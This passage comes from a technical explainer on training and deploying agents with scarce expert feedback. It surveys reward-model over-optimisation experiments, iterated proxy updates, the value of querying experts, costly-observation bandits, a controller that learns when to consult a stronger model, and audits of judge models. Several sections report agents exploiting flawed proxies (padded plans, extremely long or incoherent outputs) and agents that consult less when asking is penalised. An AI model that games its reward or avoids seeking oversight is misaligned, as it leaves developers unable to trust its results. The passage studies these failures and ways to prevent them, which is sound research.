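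The first formula is for best-of-n sampling and the second is for reinforcement learning. In both, α sets the early improvement and β sets how quickly it wears off. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the first formula, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of about 150. Picking from 22,000 answers instead raises d to 3 and lowers the gain to 0.75, even though the proxy score is higher.

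Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the expert's score fell more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Those proxies couldn't score anything before training, whereas a current language model can grade a plan before it has been given any verdicts. Gao and colleagues also tested the usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model. In their set-up, it had the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't improve the expert's score at a given amount of drift. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

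Over-optimisation doesn't always happen quickly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model for 100 steps on tasks with an answer key that the reward never used. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the model's true accuracy throughout. In *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) trained research agents on cheap measurements of progress, and the agents improved on a separate final evaluation in all four research environments. But both studies used tasks where a program can measure success. On tasks that need an expert's judgement, Ye and Benton saw over-optimisation within a few hundred steps when they used an untrained proxy.

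### How far to optimise on one batch of verdicts

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of repeated updating. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with a fresh proxy but the same α and β. The total gain is then

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k$$

The last term is the benefit of updating. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, as does going from two to four or from four to eight. The prediction assumes that distances add up across rounds, which the paper leaves for others to check.

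*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds with a simulated expert and also found diminishing returns, with most methods gaining little after the third round. Heavy optimisation pushed the expert's score below zero in the first round. The score stayed positive in later rounds, but some over-optimisation remained even in the fourth.

A larger first batch of verdicts also brings diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simple model of the problem, the greatest possible gain grows roughly in proportion to

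$$\sqrt{\min(K,\ \ln M)}$$

where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Developers should therefore let K grow in line with ln M. If they optimise less, they forgo some of the gain, and if they optimise more, they risk over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence, because ln 10 is 2.3.

Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons by a model with 70 billion parameters. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, the formula implies that this 500-fold increase raises the greatest possible gain by only 40%. The square-root curve fitted the results closely, though for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm, which also flattens quickly, fitted about as well.

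The proof assumes that developers choose all the pairs before seeing any verdicts. It therefore shows how little a larger first batch adds, but not how much better the loop would do with the same number of comparisons.

### What to carry over between rounds

Wolf and colleagues collected verdicts on 1,000 prompts in each round and found that training each new proxy on all the verdicts so far was clearly better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the proxies from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, at least for small proxies.

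The safest choice was to restart the agent from the original model each round. Once an agent had over-optimised, training it further from that point didn't bring it back, even though the proxy had improved. Restarting discards computation but keeps all the expert's verdicts, so it makes sense when the expert's time is the scarce resource. Ye and Benton likewise found over-optimisation hard to reverse, although most of their runs continued from the latest model.

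Updating the proxy doesn't always require new verdicts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained a model to write critiques of pairs of answers, and a second model to predict how well each critique matched one written by a human. The second model gradually lost accuracy as the critiques changed, unless they updated it throughout training. These updates needed no further human work, because the pairs of answers stayed the same and the researchers could compare each new critique with the human critique they already had. The expert's critique of an old plan can't be reused this way once the agent writes a different plan.

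Other methods adapt the proxy using only the agent's new outputs. The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also receives the agent's internal activations. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model sorts new answers into good and bad, and is trained on the clear cases to sharpen the distinction. But a proxy that wrongly favours padded plans will sort them among the good ones, and correcting that mistake requires a new verdict from the expert.

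### Ye and Benton's experiments

Ye and Benton tested how few verdicts the loop needs on the short stories described earlier and on research plans. The proxy was the same model as the one being trained. The expert, again a stronger language model, critiqued each output and scored it out of 100.

| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
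| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Task | Write a story of 1,000 words | Plan the best first experiment for an AI alignment project |
| Training prompts | 500 | About 300 |
| Gain from training directly on the expert's scores | 39 points | 18 points |

They report results as the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{S - S_0}{S_{\max} - S_0}$$

Here S is the expert's average score for the trained model, S₀ is the score before training, and S_max is the score after training directly on the order of 100,000 expert verdicts. For the stories, the gap between S₀ and S_max is 39 points, so recovering 35% of it means gaining about 14. S_max isn't a strict upper limit, because Ye and Benton chose that training's endpoint by hand, before the outputs became too repetitive.

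As a baseline, they trained against the proxy and used the expert only to check when to stop. This recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans.

The first version of the loop changed only the proxy's prompt, using grading guides like those in the query-selection tests. Ye and Benton generated 10 or 20 guides, tested them on 800 to 960 outputs that the expert had scored, and used the three best together as the proxy. Every 50 training steps, the expert scored 100 new outputs. If the average expert score had fallen by more than one standard deviation, they wrote new guides.

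The second version trained the proxy's weights to reproduce the expert's full critiques and scores. For the stories, the largest version began with 20,000 judgements and added 10,000 after every 800 steps, while the smallest began with 3,000 and added 1,500 after every 500 steps. For the research plans, the versions began with 6,000 or 3,000 judgements and added half as many after every 250 steps.

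| Version | Task | Gap recovered | Reduction in expert judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading guides | Stories | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| Grading guides | Research plans | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, largest batches | Stories | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, smaller batches | Stories | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning | Research plans | 100% | 10 times fewer |

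Grading guides helped with the stories but not with the research plans, where they achieved 35%, slightly less than the plain proxy's 39%. In both settings, nearly all the improvement came before the first rewrite of the guides. Putting complete examples of the expert's grading in the prompt was mostly worse, though examples specific to each story topic recovered about 35% with around 5,000 judgements.

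Fine-tuning worked much better, and updating the proxy seems to have been necessary. In a further test with the stories, Ye and Benton trained the original model again, separately against the proxy from each round. It reached full performance with the proxies from the second and third rounds, but not with the first, which had learned only from judgements of the original model's stories. All three proxies agreed with the expert about equally well at the start of training, and the difference appeared only after several hundred steps.

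These figures come from one or two runs of each method, and runs with the same data but different random seeds varied noticeably. The experiments covered only two tasks and used no human experts. Human experts may disagree with a proxy less predictably than a larger language model does, especially in the research setting, where the same company made both models. The expert that supplied the feedback also measured the results, so recovering 100% of the gap means that Claude Opus would rate the plans as highly as those from direct training. A human might not rate them equally well.

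### Written feedback or scores

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the expert's scores alone, using as many judgements as the largest version for stories. Over-optimisation began within 200 steps in every round. Each update brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert, but that agreement soon collapsed again.

The opposite experiment, which used the expert's written feedback without the score, was more successful. They showed the proxy the feedback, had it write its own grading in light of it, and then trained it to grade that way without seeing the feedback. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as training on the feedback and scores together. An expert who spends an hour on a plan may therefore do better to write down its strengths and weaknesses than to decide whether it deserves 71 or 74.

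Part of the difference may come from how the proxies grade. The proxy trained on scores outputs a number directly, while the others write out their reasoning first, so the proxies differ in both feedback and grading method.

Wang and colleagues separate the two better, because all the reward models in their comparison write critiques. They found that a model often picks the better answer for a bad reason, since with only two options it can easily guess right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where its choice was correct. Rewarding the model for matching human critiques, and not only for choosing correctly, raised its average accuracy on seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match its individual results.)

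That gain in accuracy is small, but it made a larger difference in training. Four language models judged answers from two agents, each trained against one of these reward models. In 52% of comparisons they preferred the agent whose reward model had learned from critiques, and in 39% they preferred the other agent. The rest were ties. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding matches to human critiques where those existed and correct choices everywhere else. This did worse than ignoring the critiques altogether, so they used the second model's predictions to fill in the missing rewards.

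### When training against a proxy helps

Ye and Benton give a simple argument for why an imperfect proxy can improve the expert's score. Their argument uses an output's advantage, which is the output's score minus the average score of the agent's outputs for the same prompt.

Let π(y) be the probability that the agent writes output y. A small training step makes outputs with a positive proxy advantage more likely:

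$$\Delta\pi(y) \approx \eta\,\pi(y)\,A_{\text{proxy}}(y)$$

where η is the step size. The expert's average score J is the sum of π(y) times the expert's score for y, so it changes by

$$\Delta J \approx \eta \sum_y \pi(y)\,A_{\text{proxy}}(y)\,R_{\text{expert}}(y) = \eta\,E[A_{\text{proxy}}\,A_{\text{expert}}]$$

The last step replaces the expert's scores with advantages, which doesn't change the result because the proxy's advantages average zero. The result is positive exactly when the two sets of advantages are positively correlated.

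For example, suppose the agent writes one of three plans with equal probability.

| Plan | Proxy's score | Expert's score | Proxy's advantage | Expert's advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 | 9 |

The products average 4, so a step of size 0.05 raises the expert's average score from 5 to 5.2. The proxy scores the wrong plan highest, but training on it still helps because it makes the bad plan C less likely.

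If training continues, plan C almost disappears, leaving the agent to choose between A and B, and the proxy scores B higher. The expert's average score rises to about 5.9, then falls back towards 5. It peaks when the correlation, measured on the agent's current output, reaches zero. In this example, developers could stop training at the peak by tracking the correlation.

That didn't work in Ye and Benton's experiments. In later rounds with grading guides, the correlation was sometimes positive while the expert's score was falling. They also predicted the change in the expert's score directly from the training updates. These predictions were nearly always positive, even when the score fell, and the few negative ones could greatly underestimate the fall.

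Ye and Benton suggest that the cause is that quality usually improves slowly but can collapse suddenly. A formula for one small step doesn't capture such a collapse, in which outputs may become incoherent, very long or full of invented facts. In one run, the expert's score dropped sharply at step 700, when the stories grew extremely long and began switching between languages.

Their measure averages the correlations for individual prompts, which can also mislead. If training scales the proxy's advantages to the same spread on every prompt, the expected change in the expert's score on each prompt is proportional to the correlation times the spread of the expert's scores on that prompt. Suppose one prompt has a correlation of 0.6 and a spread of 2 points, and another has a correlation of −0.2 and a spread of 8 points. The average correlation is 0.2, but the expected changes are proportional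 to 1.2 and −1.6, so the expert's average score falls.

The correlation is still useful for choosing between proxies of the same kind. Grading guides that agreed better with the expert at the start usually led to better results. But for deciding when to stop, checking the expert's average score is more reliable and takes fewer expert judgements. Ye and Benton used 100 for each check, while a precise estimate of the correlation took about 1,000.

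### Running the loop on a budget

Ye and Benton's results suggest that a fine-tuned proxy needs a first batch of at least about 3,000 judgements. With the stories, training on a small number of judgements lowered the proxy's agreement with the expert. Agreement improved only with more judgements and repeated passes over them. The smallest version used nine passes instead of three.

The fine-tuned proxies were robust enough to be updated at fixed intervals without separate checks. On a new task, developers don't know in advance how long a proxy will stay reliable, so some checks are worthwhile. In the table, the smallest version for stories runs for 2,000 steps, with an added check of 100 outputs after every 100 steps. No check is needed when the proxy is updated, because the new batch already shows how the expert scores the latest outputs.

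| Training step | Use of the expert | Judgements | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First batch for the proxy | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 100–400 | Four checks | 400 | 3,400 |
| 500 | Update | 1,500 | 4,900 |
| 600–900 | Four checks | 400 | 5,300 |
| 1,000 | Update | 1,500 | 6,800 |
| 1,100–1,400 | Four checks | 400 | 7,200 |
| 1,500 | Update | 1,500 | 8,700 |
| 1,600–2,000 | Five checks | 500 | 9,200 |

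The checks take up 18% of the budget. Developers can recover some of this by adding the checked outputs to the next update's training data, but an output used to train a proxy is no longer a fair test of it. With grading guides, selection and checks take most of the budget. A round of 350 steps uses up to 800 judgements to choose the guides and 700 for checks, but only ten to write each guide.

A check of 100 outputs can only detect fairly large changes. If the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two checks has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Stopping whenever the score falls by more than that would give a false alarm in about one check in six, even if the agent's quality hadn't changed. It is worth having the expert score another 100 outputs before asking for the 1,500 needed for an early update. Developers should also save a copy of the agent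 at every check, so they can go back to the last good version if the fall is real instead of trying to repair the current one.

The loop can end when an update no longer raises the expert's score above its previous best. Wolf and colleagues reached this point after about three rounds in their experiments, but Ye and Benton did too few runs to show a typical number.

The 9,200 judgements in the table would take an expert nearly five months of full-time work at five minutes each, or more than four and a half years at an hour each. The expert with ten hours could provide enough feedback to produce one grading guide, but not to test whether it improves on the agent's own ranking. For Haiku's research plans, such guides brought no improvement. With so little time, it is safer to have the expert read the plans on the agent's shortlist than to train against the proxy.

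## Deciding when to ask while acting

While acting, an agent must decide case by case whether to follow its internal preference or use one of its few queries to ask the expert.

### The value of one query

Suppose an agent decides which plans a laboratory should run. Running a good plan gains 10, running a bad one loses 10, and skipping a plan gives 0. If the agent thinks a plan has a 70% chance of being good, running it is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the agent first asked an expert who is always right, it would run the plan only if it was good, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. Asking therefore adds 3 on average, so the agent should ask if the query itself reduces the payoff by less than 3.

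In general, the agent should ask if

$$E\big[\max_a E[U(a)\mid \text{verdict}]\big] - \max_a E[U(a)] > c$$

where U(a) is the payoff from action a and c is the cost of the query. The left-hand side is the expected value of sample information.

| Chance that the plan is good | Payoff without asking | Payoff with an exact verdict | Value of the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 3 |
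| 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In this example, the value of an exact verdict is the probability that the agent's own choice is wrong, times the penalty of 10 for a mistake. If the penalty for a query is 1, the agent should ask whenever its estimate lies between 10% and 90%.

A query is worth less when the expert is fallible. If the expert is right 80% of the time, a query about the plan the agent rates at 70% is worth 1 instead of 3. If the agent rates a plan at 80% or more, the query is worth nothing, because running the plan would be at least as good as skipping it even after a negative verdict.

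### Answers that help with later cases

The one-step rule counts only the benefit to the current case. Suppose the next 100 plans all rely on the same new method, and they are all good if the method is sound and all bad otherwise. The agent is 95% sure it is sound and doesn't see how the plans turn out. An exact verdict is worth 0.5 for any one plan, less than the penalty of 1 for asking, so the agent never asks. But one verdict at the start would settle all 100 plans and be worth 50.

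Multiplying the value of one query by the number of later cases isn't always enough. Suppose the expert is right 80% of the time and the agent is 85% sure that the method is sound. One negative verdict would lower its confidence to 59%, so it would still run the plans. One verdict alone therefore has no value, even over 100 plans. Two independent negative verdicts would lower its confidence to 26%, and it would skip the plans. The chance that two verdicts stop a bad method, minus the chance that they stop a sound one, is 6.2%. They are therefore worth 0.62 per plan, or 62 in all, for a cost of at most 2. An agent that looks only one query ahead would miss this value because it would see no benefit in making the first query.

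### Paying to see the reward

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study the general form of this problem. At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives a reward, but sees the reward only if it accepts a penalty c. It aims to maximise its total reward, seen and unseen, minus the penalties. One of their examples is a clinical trial, where the rewards are patients' outcomes and measuring them takes expensive tests.

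Even in the simplest case, a bandit problem with a fixed set of options, the exact long-run value of a query is impractical to compute. If rewards are either 0 or 1, the number of situations to consider grows in proportion to $n^{2K}$, where n is the number of steps and K the number of options. For six options and 10,000 steps, that is $10^{48}$. There is also no equivalent of Weitzman's reservation value, because the choice between two options can depend on the value of a third.

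Krueger and colleagues therefore propose a rule of thumb, the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best, and calls this number $\hat m$. It keeps asking as long as

$$c\,\hat m < \alpha \times (\text{expected loss from committing now})$$

where α is a setting that controls its eagerness to ask. Suppose α is 1, each query costs 2 and $\hat m$ is 40, so changing its mind would cost 80. If the agent expects to lose 120 over the remaining steps by committing now, it asks. If it expects to lose only 60, it commits to the option that looks best and never asks again.

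In simulations with query costs of 2 and 50, this heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance varied less with the cost. Some alternatives ignored the cost and sometimes did badly as a result.

When actions also affect which situations come next, some queries are pointless. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing that position's value can't improve a player's choices. Krueger and colleagues tested a method that sets the number of queries for each situation in proportion to

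$$\frac{\text{remaining episodes} \times \text{value of knowing the reward}}{c}$$

With 4,000 episodes left, a value of 0.01 per episode and a query cost of 10, the agent asks four times. This method did well in an environment with many unavoidable situations, but it asked too often in one where the only reward came at the end of a chain of ten steps. In that second environment, a method that simulated different numbers of queries in advance did better, and never asking did remarkably well when the query cost was high. Krueger and colleagues don't regard these small experiments as a rigorous evaluation.

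### How many answers to buy

Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023), calculate how many queries are worth buying over a whole run. Suppose an agent asks in the first n of T cases and never again. Its total loss, including the cost of asking, is at most about

$$cn + \frac{KT}{\sqrt n}$$

Here K measures how hard the problem is to learn. The first term is the cost of the queries, and the second is the loss from mistakes, which shrinks as the agent learns more. The total is lowest at $n = (KT/2c)^{2/3}$. If K and c are both 1, the agent should ask about 292 times in 10,000 cases and about 6,300 times in a million, so the share of cases in which it asks falls from 2.9% to 0.6%. If each query costs eight times as much, the best number of queries falls to a quarter.

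The resulting loss grows in proportion to $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, and Tucker and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a slower growth rate in the worst case. With free feedback, the loss would grow only with √T. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) instead simulates possible futures to choose its queries. In their supplementary material, Tucker and colleagues note that this approach needs far more computation and that its original tests on bandits ran for at most 40 steps.

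If each query costs c, the agent can also work out which near ties to leave unresolved. Telling apart two options that differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² queries, while choosing the wrong one for all T cases loses TΔ. Suppose T is 10,000 and c is 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a gap of 0.1 takes 100 queries to detect and would otherwise lose up to 1,000, so the agent should ask. A gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 queries to detect and would lose at most 100, so the agent should pick one without asking. The break-even gap is $(c/T)^{1/3}$, here about 0.05.

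With a fixed set of options, an agent can make all its queries first without increasing its average loss. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) prove this in *The Price of Knowledge* by rearranging any strategy that mixes steps with and without queries. The new strategy first takes all the steps with queries, in their original order. It then picks at random one of the actions that the original would have taken without a query, and repeats it to the end. The agent learns nothing from unqueried steps, so moving them to the end doesn't change what it learns or its average loss. Schur and colleagues also allow some options to cost more to query than others. An agent can then avoid an expensive query if it learns enough from cheaper queries about similar options.

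This result doesn't apply when each case is different, because the agent may meet an unfamiliar plan long after it has stopped asking. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) studies agents that receive a description of each case before choosing. If the rewards follow a fixed pattern and each case has one clearly best option, the total loss over T cases can grow as slowly as log T. If the pattern can change arbitrarily, the loss grows with $T^{2/3}$, because the agent must keep checking. Going from 10,000 cases to a million multiplies log T by 1.5 and $T^{2/3}$ by about 22.

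### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

An agent can ask whenever the answers it has already received don't settle the case, instead of estimating the value of each query. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the KWIK framework for this kind of learning. The agent must either give an accurate answer or admit that it doesn't know, in which case it learns the correct one.

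For example, suppose the expert accepts or rejects plans by one of 1,024 possible rules. The agent answers only if all the rules that fit the past verdicts agree on the new plan, so it never makes a mistake. Otherwise it says "I don't know" and asks the expert, whose verdict eliminates at least one rule. The agent therefore asks at most 1,023 times.

Allowing one mistake cuts the maximum in the example from 1,023 queries to 62, provided the agent finds out when it has made the mistake. The agent can go with the majority of the rules whenever at most 32 disagree, and ask otherwise. Each query then eliminates at least 33 rules, so there can be at most 31 queries before a mistake. If the majority turns out to be wrong, at most 32 rules remain, and 31 more queries are enough to find the right one. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) analyse this trade-off between mistakes and queries in *Trading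 off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*.

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to noisy comparisons. Its algorithm, AURORA, keeps every model of the expert's preferences that fits the past answers reasonably well. If the same option is best under all these models in a new case, the agent takes it without asking. Otherwise, it asks the expert to compare two of the options that could still be best.

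Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of options, they prove that

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \min\!\left(\sqrt T,\ \frac{d}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \text{queries} \lesssim \min\!\left(T,\ \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}\right)$$

T is the number of cases. The eluder dimension, d, is roughly the length of the longest run of cases in which the agent couldn't have predicted any answer from the earlier ones. If preferences are a weighted sum of five features, d is about five. Δ is the smallest margin, across all possible cases, by which the expert prefers the best option to any other. The table gives the bounds for T = 10,000 and d = 5.

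| Smallest margin Δ | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |

The agent soon stops asking if the best option is always clear, but it may ask every time if options are nearly tied. Sekhari and colleagues prove that any method with the best possible worst-case regret, not just AURORA, sometimes needs a number of queries proportional to T.

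Their analysis counts regret and queries separately and doesn't treat a query as a loss. If each query reduces the agent's total reward, the agent should often accept the small loss from guessing between two nearly equal options instead of asking, as in Tucker and colleagues' calculation.

The guarantee is still useful when there are a few near ties. Another bound on the number of queries is roughly $N^2 + d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where N is the number of cases with a margin of at most ε. If 20 of the 10,000 cases have margins of 0.5 or less, the bound is 400 + 100 = 500 queries. With 100 such cases, the bound exceeds the total number of cases, so it no longer limits the agent's queries.

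Comparisons can also let the agent outperform its expert. In tasks with several steps, Sekhari and colleagues assume the expert compares two possible next steps by how well the task would go if the expert took over afterwards. The expert may recognise the better step even if they would not have taken it themselves, and the agent can learn to take it.

### Learning when to consult a stronger model

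Language-model agents rarely have a clear set of rules to eliminate. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small controller, ARIA, to decide when an inexpensive model should consult a stronger one. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave written advice. ARIA could request advice before each step, when progress stalled, or just before delivering the result, up to four times per task.

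ARIA decides whether to consult based only on the stage of the task, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the agent has already had advice, and not on the working model's confidence. The three factors give 24 possible states. During training, ARIA records the average result of consulting and of not consulting in each state, and it later picks the option with the better average.

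A task scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a penalty for each consultation. The parameter λ sets this penalty and is roughly the total penalty for consulting at every opportunity. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a typical task has ten opportunities. Each consultation then lowers the score by 0.01, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point.

The table gives the share of tasks solved and the total cost with λ at 0.1, averaged over three runs. The tests cover software engineering (SWE-bench Verified), command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and telecoms customer service (τ²-bench).

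| Policy | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never consult | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| The agent system decides by itself | 29.3%, $15.77 | 30.0%, $18.47 | 87.5%, $6.16 |
| Consult at random | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
| Always consult, up to four times | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
| ARIA | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
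| The stronger model does all the work | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

On SWE-bench Verified, ARIA closed 68% of the gap between the two models at less than half the cost of using the stronger one throughout. The timing of consultations seems to matter, because consulting at random took nearly as many calls per task (2.53, against ARIA's 2.78) but solved far fewer tasks.

The comparison with always consulting is less clear, because that policy uses its four calls at the first four opportunities, while ARIA made over half its calls on SWE-bench Verified just before delivery. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit for always consulting to ten calls, that policy solved about 55% of those tasks, more than ARIA, but it cost more and made nearly twice as many consultations.

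A simple fixed schedule of consulting at the start, before delivery and when progress stalled also did nearly as well as ARIA, solving 41.3% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks for $21.50. ARIA had ten more successes in 150 attempts, a difference that could be chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the two performed equally well, though ARIA cost 9% less.

### Asking before an irreversible act

So far we have assumed that the agent can make up for a mistake by doing well later. If a mistake causes a loss of 10,000 instead of 10, and a query causes a loss of 1, then under the one-step rule the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds one in 10,000, but few agents can estimate their own reliability that precisely.

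A low average error rate isn't enough either, because an agent with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore measures success by the probability of avoiding disaster over the whole run. The agent can ask a mentor to show what they would do in its place.

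They first show that, in general, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a disaster in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that would be learnable in an ordinary problem without disasters, the agent can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

This relies on an assumption called local generalisation. Under this assumption, if the mentor approved an action in one situation, taking it in a similar situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant. The agent can therefore decide when to ask based on how unfamiliar the situation is, without knowing how likely it is to be wrong.

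Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that must also earn a high reward in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Without help, the problem can't be solved, because if one of two untried actions leads to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, the agent can't tell which is which. Their agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar ones. They prove that its average loss relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both fall towards zero, even if it never meets the same situation twice.

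The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. The bound on total loss grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound after a million steps is about 32,000 with one dimension and about 534,000 with ten. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it doesn't protect against disasters that the mentor would cause.

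### Confident errors, learned silence and late answers

An agent that is confident but wrong doesn't ask when it should. Suppose it is 99% sure that each plan of a certain type is good, but only 60% of them are. It estimates that a query is worth 0.1, so it won't give up 1 to ask. The query is actually worth 4. If the agent doesn't see the outcomes of its plans, it can repeat this mistake indefinitely.

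Language models are prone to misjudging their own competence. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best models did so in more than one in five cases, and it proposes training models to judge their competence better. That could make such errors rarer, but the agent would still not ask about the ones that remained.

Another remedy is to base the decision on something other than confidence, which Sowietzki and colleagues' experiment supports. When the agent system itself decided whether to consult, it did so only 0.4 to 0.6 times per task on average, mostly in the last third of the work. ARIA consulted more often and earlier, and solved more tasks. The evidence for asking in unfamiliar situations is mathematical and depends on local generalisation. Neither remedy reliably catches errors in familiar kinds of cases that show no sign of trouble, such as a habit of overrating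 padded plans, so random audits are needed to find them.

An agent penalized for asking can also learn not to ask when it needs help. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised λ, ARIA consulted less and solved fewer SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Penalty λ | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| 0.35 | 2.03 | 34.0% | $18.78 |
| 0.50 | 1.55 | 29.3% | $16.63 |

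The exact figures for the two stricter policies are uncertain because they were calculated from the first policy's training records rather than from new training runs. The lowest of the three penalties gave the best trade-off. The obvious way to set the penalty is to match it to the actual cost of a consultation and the value of a solved task. Later results were given full weight, because discounting them would make the immediate penalty for advice look too large compared with a success at the end.

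Even with a suitable penalty, ARIA does not consult in states it never encountered in training. On τ²-bench, an error had appeared in every unseen state, so the first visible error would not have triggered a consultation. Consulting by default in unseen states would follow the principle of asking when a situation is unfamiliar, but it would add some unnecessary calls.

The agent also has to use the advice. In 58% of ARIA's failures on SWE-bench Verified, the main problem was that the working model ignored relevant advice. Since ARIA learns only from final results, ignored advice makes consulting look less useful than it could be.

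Finally, an answer may arrive too late for the current decision. Tucker and colleagues give the example of moderating short-lived messages, where the system must decide before any human can look. A late verdict can still improve later decisions. In the earlier example with 100 plans, an exact verdict on the shared method was worth 50. If 20 plans go ahead before it arrives, it is still worth 40. When mistakes are reversible, the agent can therefore act at once and use the answer for future cases. Tucker and colleagues' guarantees cover agents that act before seeing any feedback on the current case, but not long delays between a query and its answer.

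Before taking an irreversible action, the agent has to wait for the answer. Plaut and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the mentor responds before the agent acts, as a backup driver does in a self-driving car. Keeping someone on call is expensive. Krueger and colleagues suggest a query cost that varies with the situation and could be higher when the expert is busy. They assume immediate answers, but point out that this is impossible when an agent acts much faster than a human can respond. The agent then has to slow down or ask well before it reaches the irreversible step.

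## Checking the internal preference with a small sample of costly judgements

An audit is a query used to check the internal preference rather than to help choose an option. Developers often skip this step. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how language models now act as judges in reward modelling and in filtering training data. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines treat these judges' verdicts as true or apply rough fixes, such as asking the judge several times.

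### Correcting the cheap average

Suppose an agent has written 10,000 short answers, and its internal preference passes 85% of them. An expert audits 200 answers chosen at random and passes 76%, while the internal preference passes 84% of the same answers. The internal preference is therefore 8 points too lenient on this sample, and the corrected pass rate for all 10,000 is 85 − 8 = 77%.

In general, with N cheap verdicts G and n expert verdicts H, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a fail, the estimate is

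$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j - G_j)$$

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for combining a small trusted dataset with a machine-learning system's predictions, and this estimate is its simplest case. The estimate is right on average however bad the internal preference is, because the second term cancels any bias in the first.

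The confidence interval depends on how often the two verdicts differ, which the two pass rates alone don't show. Suppose the 200 audits come out as follows.

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal preference passes | 144 | 24 | 168 |
| Internal preference fails | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

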